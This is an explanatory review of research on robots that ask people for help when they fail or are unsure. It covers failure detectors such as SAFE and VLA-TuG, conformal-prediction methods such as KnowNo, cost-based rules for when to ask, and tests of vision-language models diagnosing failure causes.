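# Robots that ask people for help after they fail: when to ask, what to ask, and whom

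## What it means for a robot to ask for help

A robot working in a home, a warehouse or a tunnel will eventually meet a situation that its developers did not prepare it for. One remedy is for the robot to stop, or hold off from acting, and ask a person for information, a correction or physical help. Roboticists have worked on such systems since the late 1990s. The requests range from a yes-or-no question about a camera image to a call for someone to walk over and deal with a stalled motor.

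*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives a household example that illustrates most of the problem. Someone buys a factory-trained robot and tells it, "get my mug", but the robot crashes into the coffee table. In the factory it saw only ceramic and metal mugs, and this user's mug is glass. The robot isn't broken, and the user has no obvious way to tell that the glass caused the failure, rather than the table or the mug's location.

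### From the crash to the next attempt

Before anyone can help, someone has to notice that the attempt failed. Peng and colleagues rely on the user, who saw the crash. A robot working alone has to detect the failure itself, and may miss it. The trash-collecting robot in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) sometimes dropped the object it was holding, then repeatedly ran object detection without registering the loss.

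The next step is diagnosis, which means naming the cause. A robot can sense that its gripper is empty without any indication of why. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates failures in which each cause has its own repair. If the grip was weak, the robot should squeeze harder and retry, but if the object was heavy, it should lift differently. A wrong diagnosis therefore leads to the wrong repair. For example, a robot that wrongly attributes the crash to the coffee table will plan a wider path and fail at the glass mug again.

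The robot then has to decide whether to ask at all. Pathak and Krishna treat this as a choice among acting on the diagnosis, consulting another onboard sensor and interrupting a person. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) work on robots that explore tunnels. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, they point out that frequent requests overload the operator and late ones can leave the robot beyond recovery.

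A robot also needs someone to ask. IEEE Spectrum's *We Need Robots That Are Smart Enough to Ask for Help* suggests that a home robot could ask an anonymous crowd worker for a small fee, a trained helper for a larger one, or the owner, if the household does not want strangers looking around. Some commercial robots have remote staff who can help. When several people are available, the robot needs a way to choose among them. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a method that sends each failure to the most competent operator while spreading the workload. In simulations and a user study, this method did better than random assignment.

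The question has to suit the person who receives it. The owner of the mug can do little with "grasp policy failed" but can easily answer "should I pick up glass mugs the way I pick up ceramic ones?" In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the recipient's knowledge in a browser game. They gave the same written requests to people who could see the relevant labels or controls and to people who could not. Those who could see them succeeded in 76.2% of trials, compared with 47.9% for those who could not.

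Finally, the robot has to use the answer, either to save the current attempt or to change how it behaves later. Peng and colleagues use it to change later behavior. They collect one demonstration of the task from the user, find which feature of the scene made the robot fail (for instance, by checking what it would have done with a ceramic mug), and ask the user whether that feature should matter. If the user says the material is irrelevant, they copy the demonstration many times with the material changed and train the robot further on the copies.

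These groups each study part of the loop and hold the rest fixed. Pathak and Krishna replace the human with a script that gives the true cause 80% of the time, however the robot words its question. Ekpo and colleagues study the wording but not when to ask. A good result on one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole loop would work in a home.

### Policies, shifts and failures

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the robot takes action a in state s. Developers can write a policy by hand, but they often train one by imitation learning. People demonstrate the task, commonly by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy to copy them.

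Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka and colleagues, 2025) defines these as systems that require camera images and an instruction in words as inputs and directly generate control commands. A model that only picks from a set of ready-made skills does not qualify. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) and fine-tune it on robot data, usually so that it outputs a short run of future movements at a time.

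Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. Peng and colleagues divide it into state shifts, where the scene has changed, and reward shifts, where the user wants something other than what the designers trained for. The glass mug is a state shift. But suppose this user thinks of the glass object as a cup, and "my mug" means the ceramic one on the shelf. Then the material matters, and training the robot to treat glass like ceramic would make it worse at its job. A camera image of the kitchen looks the same in both cases, so collecting more images can't show which case applies, but a brief answer from the user can.

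Small changes in the position of objects can make a robot model fail. Kadam and Parsa report on OpenVLA and π0, two vision-language-action models that score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Both fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A later model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. These results come from a simulator, and performance in a real kitchen may be better or worse, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with a high benchmark score will work reliably in someone's home.

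A failure is an attempt that does not achieve what the user wanted, whether or not the robot notices. For example, a robot that brings the ceramic mug to someone who wanted the glass one has failed, even though nothing crashed. A query is any request for help that the robot initiates. An intervention is a person's correction or takeover while the robot is running. It can happen without a query, as when the user grabs the robot's arm.

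### What a query is not

People can also keep a robot out of trouble by watching it the whole time and stepping in. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, call this human-gated. They call the arrangement robot-gated if the robot decides when it needs help. Under human gating, the switch from robot to person is a function I(s, a_r, a_h) of the state, the robot's intended action and the action the person would take instead, so the person can compare the two actions. Under robot gating, the function is I(s, a_r), so the robot has the harder problem of judging whether it needs help without knowing what the person would do.

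Robot gating saves people's attention. Satyandra Gupta, an engineer at the University of Maryland, called it "human-on-call" in Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015) and argued that it lets one remote operator serve several robots. But nobody may be watching when the robot fails to notice that it is in trouble. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) warns that such a failure can have catastrophic consequences, so some systems let either the robot or the person start the exchange. The phrase "human-in-the-loop" doesn't reliably indicate who starts it. Gupta reserves the phrase for constant watching, while Peng and colleagues and Ekpo and colleagues use it in their titles for systems that put questions or requests to people.

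In full teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from start to finish, so the robot has no need to ask for help. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* compared full teleoperation with a robot working alone and a robot that called for help when it recognised a failure. The robot working alone often got stuck in a loop before it carried anything to the collection point. The robot that called for help kept going, and its performance at the first difficulty level came close to that of full teleoperation. Some participants also said that helping on request tired them less.

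Developers also ask people questions during training. In one line of work that Peng and colleagues discuss alongside their own, people compare or rank short clips of behaviour, and their answers shape the policy. No household task is on hold while they answer, and the annotator need not own the objects the robot handles. The distinction between asking during training and asking during a task is less clear in interactive imitation learning, where a robot still in training calls on an expert to take over in difficult states. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Brown, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) designed a training rule under which the robot calls the expert only in states that are unfamiliar or risky. They found that the rule also worked at execution time, when the robot and its supervisor together reached a 100% success rate on a simulated and a physical task.

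### Asking before acting and after failing

The mug query came after a crash, but a robot can also ask while it is still unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) gives the example of a robot that must put a bowl in the microwave and has more than one to choose from. It should ask which bowl to use, because the wrong one could damage the microwave or start a fire. Gupta's group built a bin-picking robot that calls a remote operator when it is not sure that it can pick the part. He argues that in most situations, getting help at that point costs far less than recovering from a system shutdown.

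Asking before the attempt doesn't always work, because some causes of failure are invisible until the robot touches something. Pathak and Krishna trained classifiers to name the cause of a failure from a single camera image taken before the attempt. When the robot had failed to find its object, accuracy was 91%, since a blocked view, an empty table and dim light are all visible in advance. When the object had slipped from the gripper, accuracy was 37%, about what guessing would give, since grip force, weight and friction show up only on contact. They acknowledge that part of this contrast follows from how they built the simulation, but a wet glass mug would pose the same difficulty in a real kitchen.

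A robot's uncertainty also doesn't always show when it needs help. In a simulated driving run that Cai and colleagues describe, the car in front suddenly turned right, and the human judged that an intervention was needed. A common measure of the policy's uncertainty gave no warning, so a robot that asked for help only when uncertain would have kept driving.

A practical robot therefore needs to be able to ask for help both before and after a failure. Asking beforehand prevents damage that no answer can undo, while asking afterward deals with causes the robot could not have seen or had no doubts about. Jiang and colleagues say a timely request is meant both to prevent failures and to help the robot recover from them.

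### What a person can supply

The simplest thing a robot can ask for is a fact, such as what made the mug slip. Asking for a preference can look much the same on the screen ("does it matter that this one is glass?"), but only the user knows the preference, while the robot may be able to find the fact with its own sensors. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, force readings from the wrist and gripper identified the cause of a slipped grasp 99% of the time. IEEE Spectrum's sample household questions include both kinds. Anyone in the house could look up the answer to "What's the correct drawer for the spatula?", but the answer to "Should I water the plants?" may depend on what the owner wants.

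Some help is nonverbal. The user can demonstrate the task by steering the robot's arm to fetch the glass mug, which gives the robot an example to copy. The user can perform a physical action, such as picking the mug up off the floor or replacing a broken sensor (an example from Ekpo and colleagues). A person can also take control, to varying degrees. The operators in Jiang and colleagues' study place a waypoint on the map and let the robot drive there, while in a full takeover the person controls every movement.

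Asking for permission differs from other requests for help because the robot already has a plan and can carry it out. It asks only whether it may do so, for instance by pushing the coffee table aside to reach the mug. The person adds no skill, and perhaps no information, but takes on some responsibility for what follows.

The kind of help a robot requests matters because few people can provide every kind. A remote operator can take control of the robot but cannot pick a mug up off the floor by hand, and does not know what the robot's owner calls a cup. The owner knows that but often misjudges why the robot failed.

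### Collaborative control

*Collaborative Control* (1999), by Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur of Carnegie Mellon University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, was an early and influential paper on robots that ask their operators questions. It proposed that the human should not always be "in charge". The robot would work as a peer and make requests, and its software would treat the human as an imprecise and limited source of information, like any other noisy component. Fong's 2001 thesis, also called *Collaborative Control*, developed the system and applied it to driving vehicles remotely.

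*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* lists the ten questions that its small wheeled robots could ask. The robots can ask for a fact ("Can I drive through?", with a camera image), a number for a safety limit, or permission to switch a safeguard on or off. Two of the questions request a physical action ("My motors are stalled. Can you come over and help?"). They never ask for a demonstration. Each question has a minimum accuracy and expertise for the person who answers, and each type of user is rated on the same scale, which runs to 100. Novices rate 30 for accuracy and experts 100. Disabling the collision safeguards requires a rating of 100, which rules out novices, while anyone may come and look at a stalled motor. Software called the query manager puts urgent questions first and discards expired ones.

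In one trial, the researchers stood a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar detected an obstacle, so the robot stopped, sent the operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The operator saw that the cat was cardboard and answered yes, and the robot drove on.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, watched eight volunteers each spend about an hour operating a robot that could ask them questions. The questions helped people understand what was wrong with the robot, but also wore them out. Battery voltage fluctuates as a robot drives, so the robot asked about low power again and again, and one volunteer compared the messages to spam. Another stopped answering until the robot would not move without a reply. When the robot stopped because of a simulated rise in temperature and asked where to set the safety limit, two volunteers set it as high as they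 could so that the robot would not interrupt them again.

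## How a robot notices that it has failed or is unsure

A robot can only ask about a problem it has noticed. One way to notice problems is to run a failure detector, a program that monitors the attempt while the policy runs. At each moment t, the detector computes a failure score s_t, which should be high when the attempt is going wrong. It raises an alarm the first time s_t reaches a threshold h, and the robot can then stop, back up or ask for help. Designers must choose what goes into the score and where to set the threshold.

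### Signals of trouble

Some detectors compare the robot's sensors with one another. If the joint sensors show that the arm is moving, the camera picture should change to match. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a detector that uses the joint readings and the robot's recent actions to check that the camera images are current and show the expected motion. When testers replayed frozen images to the robot, it stopped safely in every trial. This kind of check would not catch a robot that reaches for the wrong mug while all its sensors are working.

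Other detectors compare the robot's successive plans. A vision-language-action model replans before it has carried out all the movements it planned, so successive plans overlap. If the plans differ where they overlap, the model may be behaving erratically. STAC measures this difference by having the model generate many plans at every step. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that generating ten plans instead of one took 1.5 times as long for π0 and 2.2 times as long for a variant called π0-FAST. That is a serious delay for a robot that has to react in real time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids it by comparing only the plans that the robot generates anyway. It also measures how far the model's internal activity is from what is normal on its training data, and it needs no examples of failure.

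Unfamiliarity alone is a weak sign of failure, though. Gu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose robot constantly meets new tasks and succeeds at many of them, so a detector that treats everything new as a failure will raise too many false alarms.

The policy's own confidence did even worse in their tests. Some vision-language-action models produce movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words, and give each token a probability. Gu and colleagues used these probabilities to detect failure in four ways. On a real robot doing tasks that were new to the detector, the four methods scored between 46 and 54 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

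### What false alarms and missed failures cost

A false alarm stops an attempt that would have succeeded and takes up someone's time. It also makes people less willing to respond to the next alarm, as with Fong's volunteer who stopped answering the robot. A missed failure leaves the robot running while it is stuck or breaking something. Gu and colleagues note that in safety-critical settings a miss can be far worse than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but causes more false alarms.

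How annoying a detector is also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose that a robot fails in 10 of every 100 attempts, and that its detector catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 20% of the successes. It will then raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

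share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of attempts that fail, T is the share of failures that the detector catches, and F is the share of successes on which it raises a false alarm. If the robot in the example improves until it fails once in 100 attempts, and the detector stays the same, only 4% of the alarms will be real. A robot that fails less often therefore needs a detector with a much lower false-alarm rate, or people will learn to ignore the alarms.

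### SAFE

Gu and colleagues built a detector, also called SAFE, that reads the policy's internal activity. A vision-language-action model turns its images and instruction into a long list of numbers, called features, then turns the features into movements. When the researchers plotted the features of π0-FAST on simulated LIBERO tasks, those from failing attempts fell in the same region even when the tasks differed. In one attempt, the features entered that region only after the robot dropped a pot.

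SAFE uses a small neural network g to recognise such patterns. In one version, called SAFE-MLP, the failure score is a running total:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

e_t stands for the features at time t, and σ maps g's output to between 0 and 1. Training raises the total on failed attempts and lowers it on successful ones. It needs only one label for each whole attempt, so nobody has to mark the moment when it went wrong. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each step.

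To see how SAFE would do on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers left some tasks out of its training. They left out three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks. They did the same with three of thirteen tasks on a real robot arm, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of the thirteen. They then measured how often a failed attempt received a higher score than a successful one. (This measure, called ROC-AUC, is the scale on which guessing gets 50.)

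In simulation, SAFE-MLP averaged 81 on the tasks it had trained on and 78 on the others. On the real arm, it scored 87 on the trained tasks and 64 on the others. No other detector in the comparison did better on the real arm, but 64 means that in more than a third of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, SAFE-MLP rated the successful attempt as more likely to be a failure. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks went wrong in more varied ways, so the features of failing attempts no longer clustered together.

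The LIBERO simulator, used for the simulated tests, ends an attempt as soon as it succeeds, while failed attempts run until the time limit. A detector that only counted seconds would have looked perfect, so all attempts at a task were cut to the same length before scores were compared.

People watched recordings of the failures and marked when they would have taken over, to test whether the alarms came early enough. In simulation, SAFE often raised its alarm before that moment. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after a single step, when the robot had hardly moved. It may have been detecting starting positions from which the policy tends to fail, which is useful but different from detecting a mistake. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or dropped the object. This was too late to prevent the failure but early enough to ask for help.

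### Training a detector on the moments before a failure

SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed attempt as an example of failure, even those after a mug has landed on the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that this teaches a detector what a failed attempt looks like instead of what an attempt looks like shortly before it fails. They trained their own detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure began. On LIBERO-X, a large set of simulated tasks, other ways of labelling the attempts lowered early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

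Gemini, a vision-language model, labelled the recordings with when each failure began and what kind it was. This cost about a cent per failed attempt, but what counts as early therefore depends on a model's judgement rather than a person's.

They tested the detector on two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with increasingly unfamiliar tasks. Some LIBERO-X tests left out individual tasks, some left out combinations of familiar elements, and the hardest left out a whole skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking. The table below gives the share of failures each detector caught by the time the failure began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random, equally often on failures and successes, would score at most 20%.

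| Test | VLA-TuG, training tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE-LSTM, new tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

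SAFE-LSTM is a version of SAFE with a different network, and Podolinsky and colleagues retrained both versions themselves. Their headline improvement of "up to 30%" is a relative gain, from 30.1 to 39.0 on new skills. Elsewhere the two approaches are often close. Every detector in the table does much worse on new tasks than VLA-TuG does on familiar ones. On the real robot, VLA-TuG leads by less than one point, and SAFE-LSTM overtakes it if the failure times are moved one second later. A score of 25.8 is also not far above what random alarms could achieve.

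Podolinsky and colleagues don't report the warning time in seconds, but their data show that it is short. More than half of the failures on their real robot were failed grasps, which began on average 4.7 seconds into the attempt. A remote helper is unlikely to look at a camera feed and respond within that time. But the robot can pause its arm after an early alarm and wait for an answer.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a failed grasp, a wrong object or a lack of progress. On LIBERO-X, where the researchers merged the rarer types to leave seven, guessing would be right 14% of the time. The detector identified the right type in about a third of failures on familiar tasks, 26% on new tasks and 20% on new skills. On new skills, the right type was among its top three predictions 56% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. The researchers suggest preparing for the riskiest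 of the three, for instance by stopping at once if one of them is dangerous. The type is also less specific than a cause, since a grasp could fail because the grip was weak or the mug was wet.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A failure score is useful only once someone sets a threshold above which it is too high. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from past cases. It also works before a robot acts, when the robot is unsure which of several actions is right.

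In that second use, the designers start with a calibration set, which is a set of past situations for which they know the correct action. For each situation, a model assigns every possible action a confidence between 0 and 1. The designers then compute a score for each situation, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means that the model gave the correct action low confidence.

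Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the designers accept discarding the correct action 10% of the time. They sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 (a fractional result would be rounded up). If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

In a new situation, the model gives four possible actions confidences of 0.48, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.05. The first two are at least 0.3, so the robot asks a person to choose between those actions. If the confidences had been 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, only the first action would have reached 0.3, and the robot would have taken that action without asking.

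The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 positions among them. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th smallest old score, in which case the correct action passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but more actions then pass the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

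The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a small set can fall well short of it. With 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve would give a threshold that keeps the correct action less than 80% of the time. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) note in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* that the calibration set also has a minimum size. This works out to 9 cases for a 10% error target and 99 for a 1% target.

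For failure alarms, designers can apply the same steps to successful attempts. They take the highest failure score from each attempt, sort these scores and pick a threshold so that a new success should set off a false alarm no more than, say, 10% of the time. Gu and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes during the attempt. This suits SAFE-MLP, whose score is a running total and so rises even during successful attempts. Designers can't tell from successes alone how many failures the detector will miss.

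Podolinsky and colleagues therefore calibrate on successes and failures together, using the Learn-then-Test method. It tries 181 thresholds and accepts one only if there is strong statistical evidence that it meets both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. If no threshold passes, it returns none. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, they could not certify even a 10% rate of early detection in at least half of their 14 runs. With a limit of 20%, they could certify a rate of 35% in seven of the runs. A developer is better off learning about these limitations before the robot reaches a customer.

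They also use their formula to calculate what share of alarms will be real. With those targets of 20% and 35%, at least 71% should be real in their data, where more than half of the attempts were failures. For a robot that fails one time in ten, the same targets guarantee only that at least 16% of its alarms are real.

### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Allen Ren and colleagues introduced conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in words, using a method called KnowNo.

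KnowNo gives a language model a written description of the scene and the user's instruction. The model writes several possible next actions, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave", and the software labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends on the sentence's length, which would bias the comparison. Conformal prediction sets a confidence threshold, and the robot acts only if exactly one option meets it. Otherwise the robot asks a person to choose among the options that meet the threshold or stop the robot.

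In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one calibration case. They score it by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the correct action at any step, because a threshold low enough for that step is low enough for the others. They used 400 calibration cases and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

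In an office kitchen, a mobile robot used KnowNo to handle deliberately ambiguous instructions, with a target success rate of 85%. It chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. When it always took the option it rated most likely and never asked for help, it chose the right plan in 62%. A simpler rule, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a set level, also reached 87% but needed help in 81% of trials.

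In a food-sorting task with several steps and a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials with KnowNo, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of the trials, and a user who had to answer that often might prefer to sort the food themselves. How often the robot asks also depends on the language model. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without running the robot, plan success stayed at 87% but requests for help rose to 86%. Both models are now several generations old, and a robot using a current one would probably ask less.

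Wang and colleagues adapted the method to teams of robots. If one language model plans for the whole team, it must choose among every combination of the robots' actions, and three robots with ten possible actions each have 1,000 combinations. In S-ATLAS, their system, the robots choose one after another, and each considers only its own ten actions, given what the others have already chosen. This also shows the user which robot needs help. A robot left with more than one option first asks its teammates to choose again in a different order, and asks a person only if it still has more than one option after a set number of tries. Wang and colleagues report that S-ATLAS asked users for help less often than one model planning for everyone, and that the difference was larger for larger teams.

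The repeated tries could make the real error rate higher than the one the user chose. The robots stop at the first order that leaves each of them with a single option, so every extra try gives them another chance to be confident and wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that changing the order leaves the guarantee intact because the order also varies in the calibration cases, but their proof doesn't seem to account for those extra chances.

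### When the guarantee fails

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least a set share of its tasks, such as 85%, if it asks for help whenever the method indicates it should. This guarantee depends on four assumptions, all of which can be false in a home.

New situations have to resemble the calibration cases for a threshold's guarantee to hold. When Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. Podolinsky and colleagues found that a standard conformal threshold with a 20% limit gave false alarms on 19% of successes on familiar tasks but 37% on new tasks. Learn-then-Test held up better. In the seven runs where it certified a threshold for the 20% limit, false alarms on new tasks stayed within the limit in five, and it met the early-detection target in four. Wang and colleagues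 mention robust versions of conformal prediction that tolerate limited differences between old and new cases, but someone still has to specify in advance how large the difference might be.

This is the most serious weakness, because the guarantee is least reliable in situations that nobody prepared the robot for, which is when it most needs help. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average error rate across all requests. If 2% of requests involve glass mugs, a robot could get every one of them wrong and still keep its overall error rate under 10%.

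The right action also has to be among the options. KnowNo's "option not listed here" partly solves this, since a person who sees it can supply the missing action. Wang and colleagues found that this doesn't work well for large teams, where the language model has trouble writing valid joint plans and often ends up at the "not listed" option. S-ATLAS avoids the problem by choosing from a complete list of the robot's possible actions. This only works if the robot already knows which objects are present. KnowNo makes a similar assumption because its language model works from a written description of the scene, so if the object detector misses the metal bowl, the robot won't ask anyone about it.

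Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers correctly, and name human error as a subject for future work. Their kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If people had answered wrongly one time in five, as often as the scripted helper in Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the robot's plan success could have dropped by 13 points, from 87% to 74%. A wrong answer can do more harm in a task with several steps, because the calibration sequences contain only correct decisions and one mistake can put the robot in a situation they don't cover.

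Finally, the robot has to be able to carry out the action. In the kitchen it chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, below the 85% target. The 11-point gap comes from failures of perception or movement, such as dropping the object, which KnowNo cannot detect. A failure detector could catch some of these, so it makes sense to run both. But the combination would not have an overall guarantee unless the two were calibrated together on whole tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest including perception and movement in the calibration, but did not do so.

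### Failures that only the user can recognise

All of these methods need someone to define failure in advance. For SAFE, the researchers labelled each attempt as a success or a failure at the assigned task. VLA-TuG's most common failure type on LIBERO-X is "wrong object", which means an object other than the one the task specifies. If a user with two mugs says "get my mug", the instruction doesn't specify which mug would be the wrong one.

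KnowNo can help if the language model is unsure. In one of its simulated tests, the user asks for a yellow block "next to the green bowl" and has a preferred side but doesn't say which. Several options remain, so the robot asks. But suppose the user says "my mug" and means the glass one, while the model gives the ceramic mug a confidence of 0.95 because most people who say "my mug" in that kitchen would mean that one. Only one option remains, so the robot picks up the ceramic mug without asking. The grasp doesn't slip, and the attempt's features look like those of any successful attempt. The failure detector therefore doesn't report a failure either, and only the user knows that anything went wrong.

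Calibration cases from the user's own home might help. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting them there, with the user stating their true intentions. The researchers needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases for their own experiments, and few owners would spend that long setting up a new robot. Without such cases, the robot depends on the user to tell it when it has brought the wrong mug.

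## When a question is worth its cost

A robot that acts on a wrong diagnosis after a failure wastes a repair, but asking for help takes up someone's attention. KnowNo asks as often as needed to keep its error rate below a chosen limit, regardless of how busy the person is. Pathak and Krishna instead assign a penalty to each outcome and calculate whether acting, checking another sensor or asking a person has the lowest average penalty.

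### The threshold for asking

Their unit of cost is one retry. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong one adds 10, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over, which brings the total to 11. If p is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, the average cost of acting on it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

A question costs 3. The person's answer names the true cause 80% of the time, is useless 15% of the time ("hard to say from here") and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The average cost of asking is therefore

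3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same average cost when p = 5/8.5, or about 0.59, and the robot should ask if p is lower. For example, if the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the average cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. If they are right 80% of the time, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

The threshold falls as questions get dearer. If a question costs C, the threshold is (8 − C)/8.5.

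| Cost of a question | Ask if the chance of a right diagnosis is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | never ask |

Once a question costs 8 or more, even a robot whose diagnosis is always wrong gains nothing by asking.

If a wrong repair adds 10 and a question adds 3, the question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of a correct repair by more than 30 percentage points.

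A larger penalty for wrong repairs raises the threshold. If a wrong repair added 100 instead of 10, the robot should ask whenever p is below 91%. However large the penalty, the threshold never exceeds 94%, because people make mistakes too. Of every 85 answers that name a cause, 80 (94%) name the right one. A robot that is right more often than that would do worse by following the person.

The formula is a standard value-of-information calculation. The hard part is finding p, which depends on the robot as well as the failure. A robot that can't interpret a clear clue in its camera image should still ask.

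### What each sensor reveals

Nobody can be sure why a real robot dropped a mug, so Pathak and Krishna caused failures deliberately in the LIBERO simulator. They made a simulated arm drop things by varying grip force, weight and friction. They kept it from finding its target by hiding or removing the object, dimming the lights or using a name it didn't know. They made it fail to put objects into a container by closing, filling or moving the container. They recorded 2,200 failures of each kind.

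They then trained classifiers to name the cause from one sensor's data at a time. If a classifier can do this, the data must contain information about the cause, but a high score can be misleading. An image classifier correctly named the cause of 99.8% of placement failures, but only 60.5% when the camera viewed the scene from new angles. Moving the container was one of the causes, and the classifier had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture.

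To catch such shortcuts, Pathak and Krishna accepted a score only if it passed three checks:

- They shuffled the cause labels and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy had to drop to the level of guessing, since otherwise the data were giving away the labels in some unintended way.
- They tested the classifier on camera angles and scene colours that it hadn't trained on. It had to keep at least three quarters of its lead over guessing.
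- They took the training and test failures from separate simulation runs, so that near-copies couldn't appear in both.

For failures to find an object, the image classifier was 91% accurate, and its accuracy held up in these checks, falling only to 81% from new camera angles. For dropped objects, the best image classifier was only 55% accurate. Always guessing the most common cause was 35% accurate, and the classifier that used force and gripper readings was 99% accurate.

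The force result shows that the force data contain the information. The image result is weaker evidence that the images lack it, since a better classifier might find something that these missed. The simulator also leaves out clues that a real camera could pick up, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load. Pathak and Krishna say they would first repeat these measurements on a physical robot.

### Six models that asked at the wrong times

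A robot would more likely use a general vision-language model than a classifier trained on 2,000 examples of its own failures. Pathak and Krishna tested six open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and two of Nvidia's Cosmos models. They gave each model eight images from a failed attempt and a list of possible causes to choose from, with "cannot be determined" as another option.

Whether a model declined to answer often depended on the order of the options. When "cannot be determined" came last, Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every dropped object. When it came first, Qwen chose it for 3% to 6% of them, and in one version of the test Qwen picked whichever option was second for 33 of 35 failures.

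Cosmos-Reason2's answers depended on where "cannot be determined" appeared among the options, so testing only one order could have given the wrong impression. When the option came first, the model chose it for every dropped object but usually named a cause when the robot couldn't find its target, roughly as a model that could recognize the limits of its images would. When the option came last, the model chose it for nearly every failure of both kinds.

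When the models did name a cause for a dropped object, none beat the 40% they would have got by always choosing the most common cause. Pathak and Krishna say the same of failures to find an object, but their results contain two exceptions. When the models had to choose a cause, Pixtral got 42% and Cosmos3-Nano 39%, which is more than the 31% they would have got by always choosing the most common cause but far below the classifier's 91%.

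The models' reported confidence didn't help either. Qwen's was 50% for every dropped object, and Cosmos-Reason2's was 100%, even when its answer was "cannot be determined".

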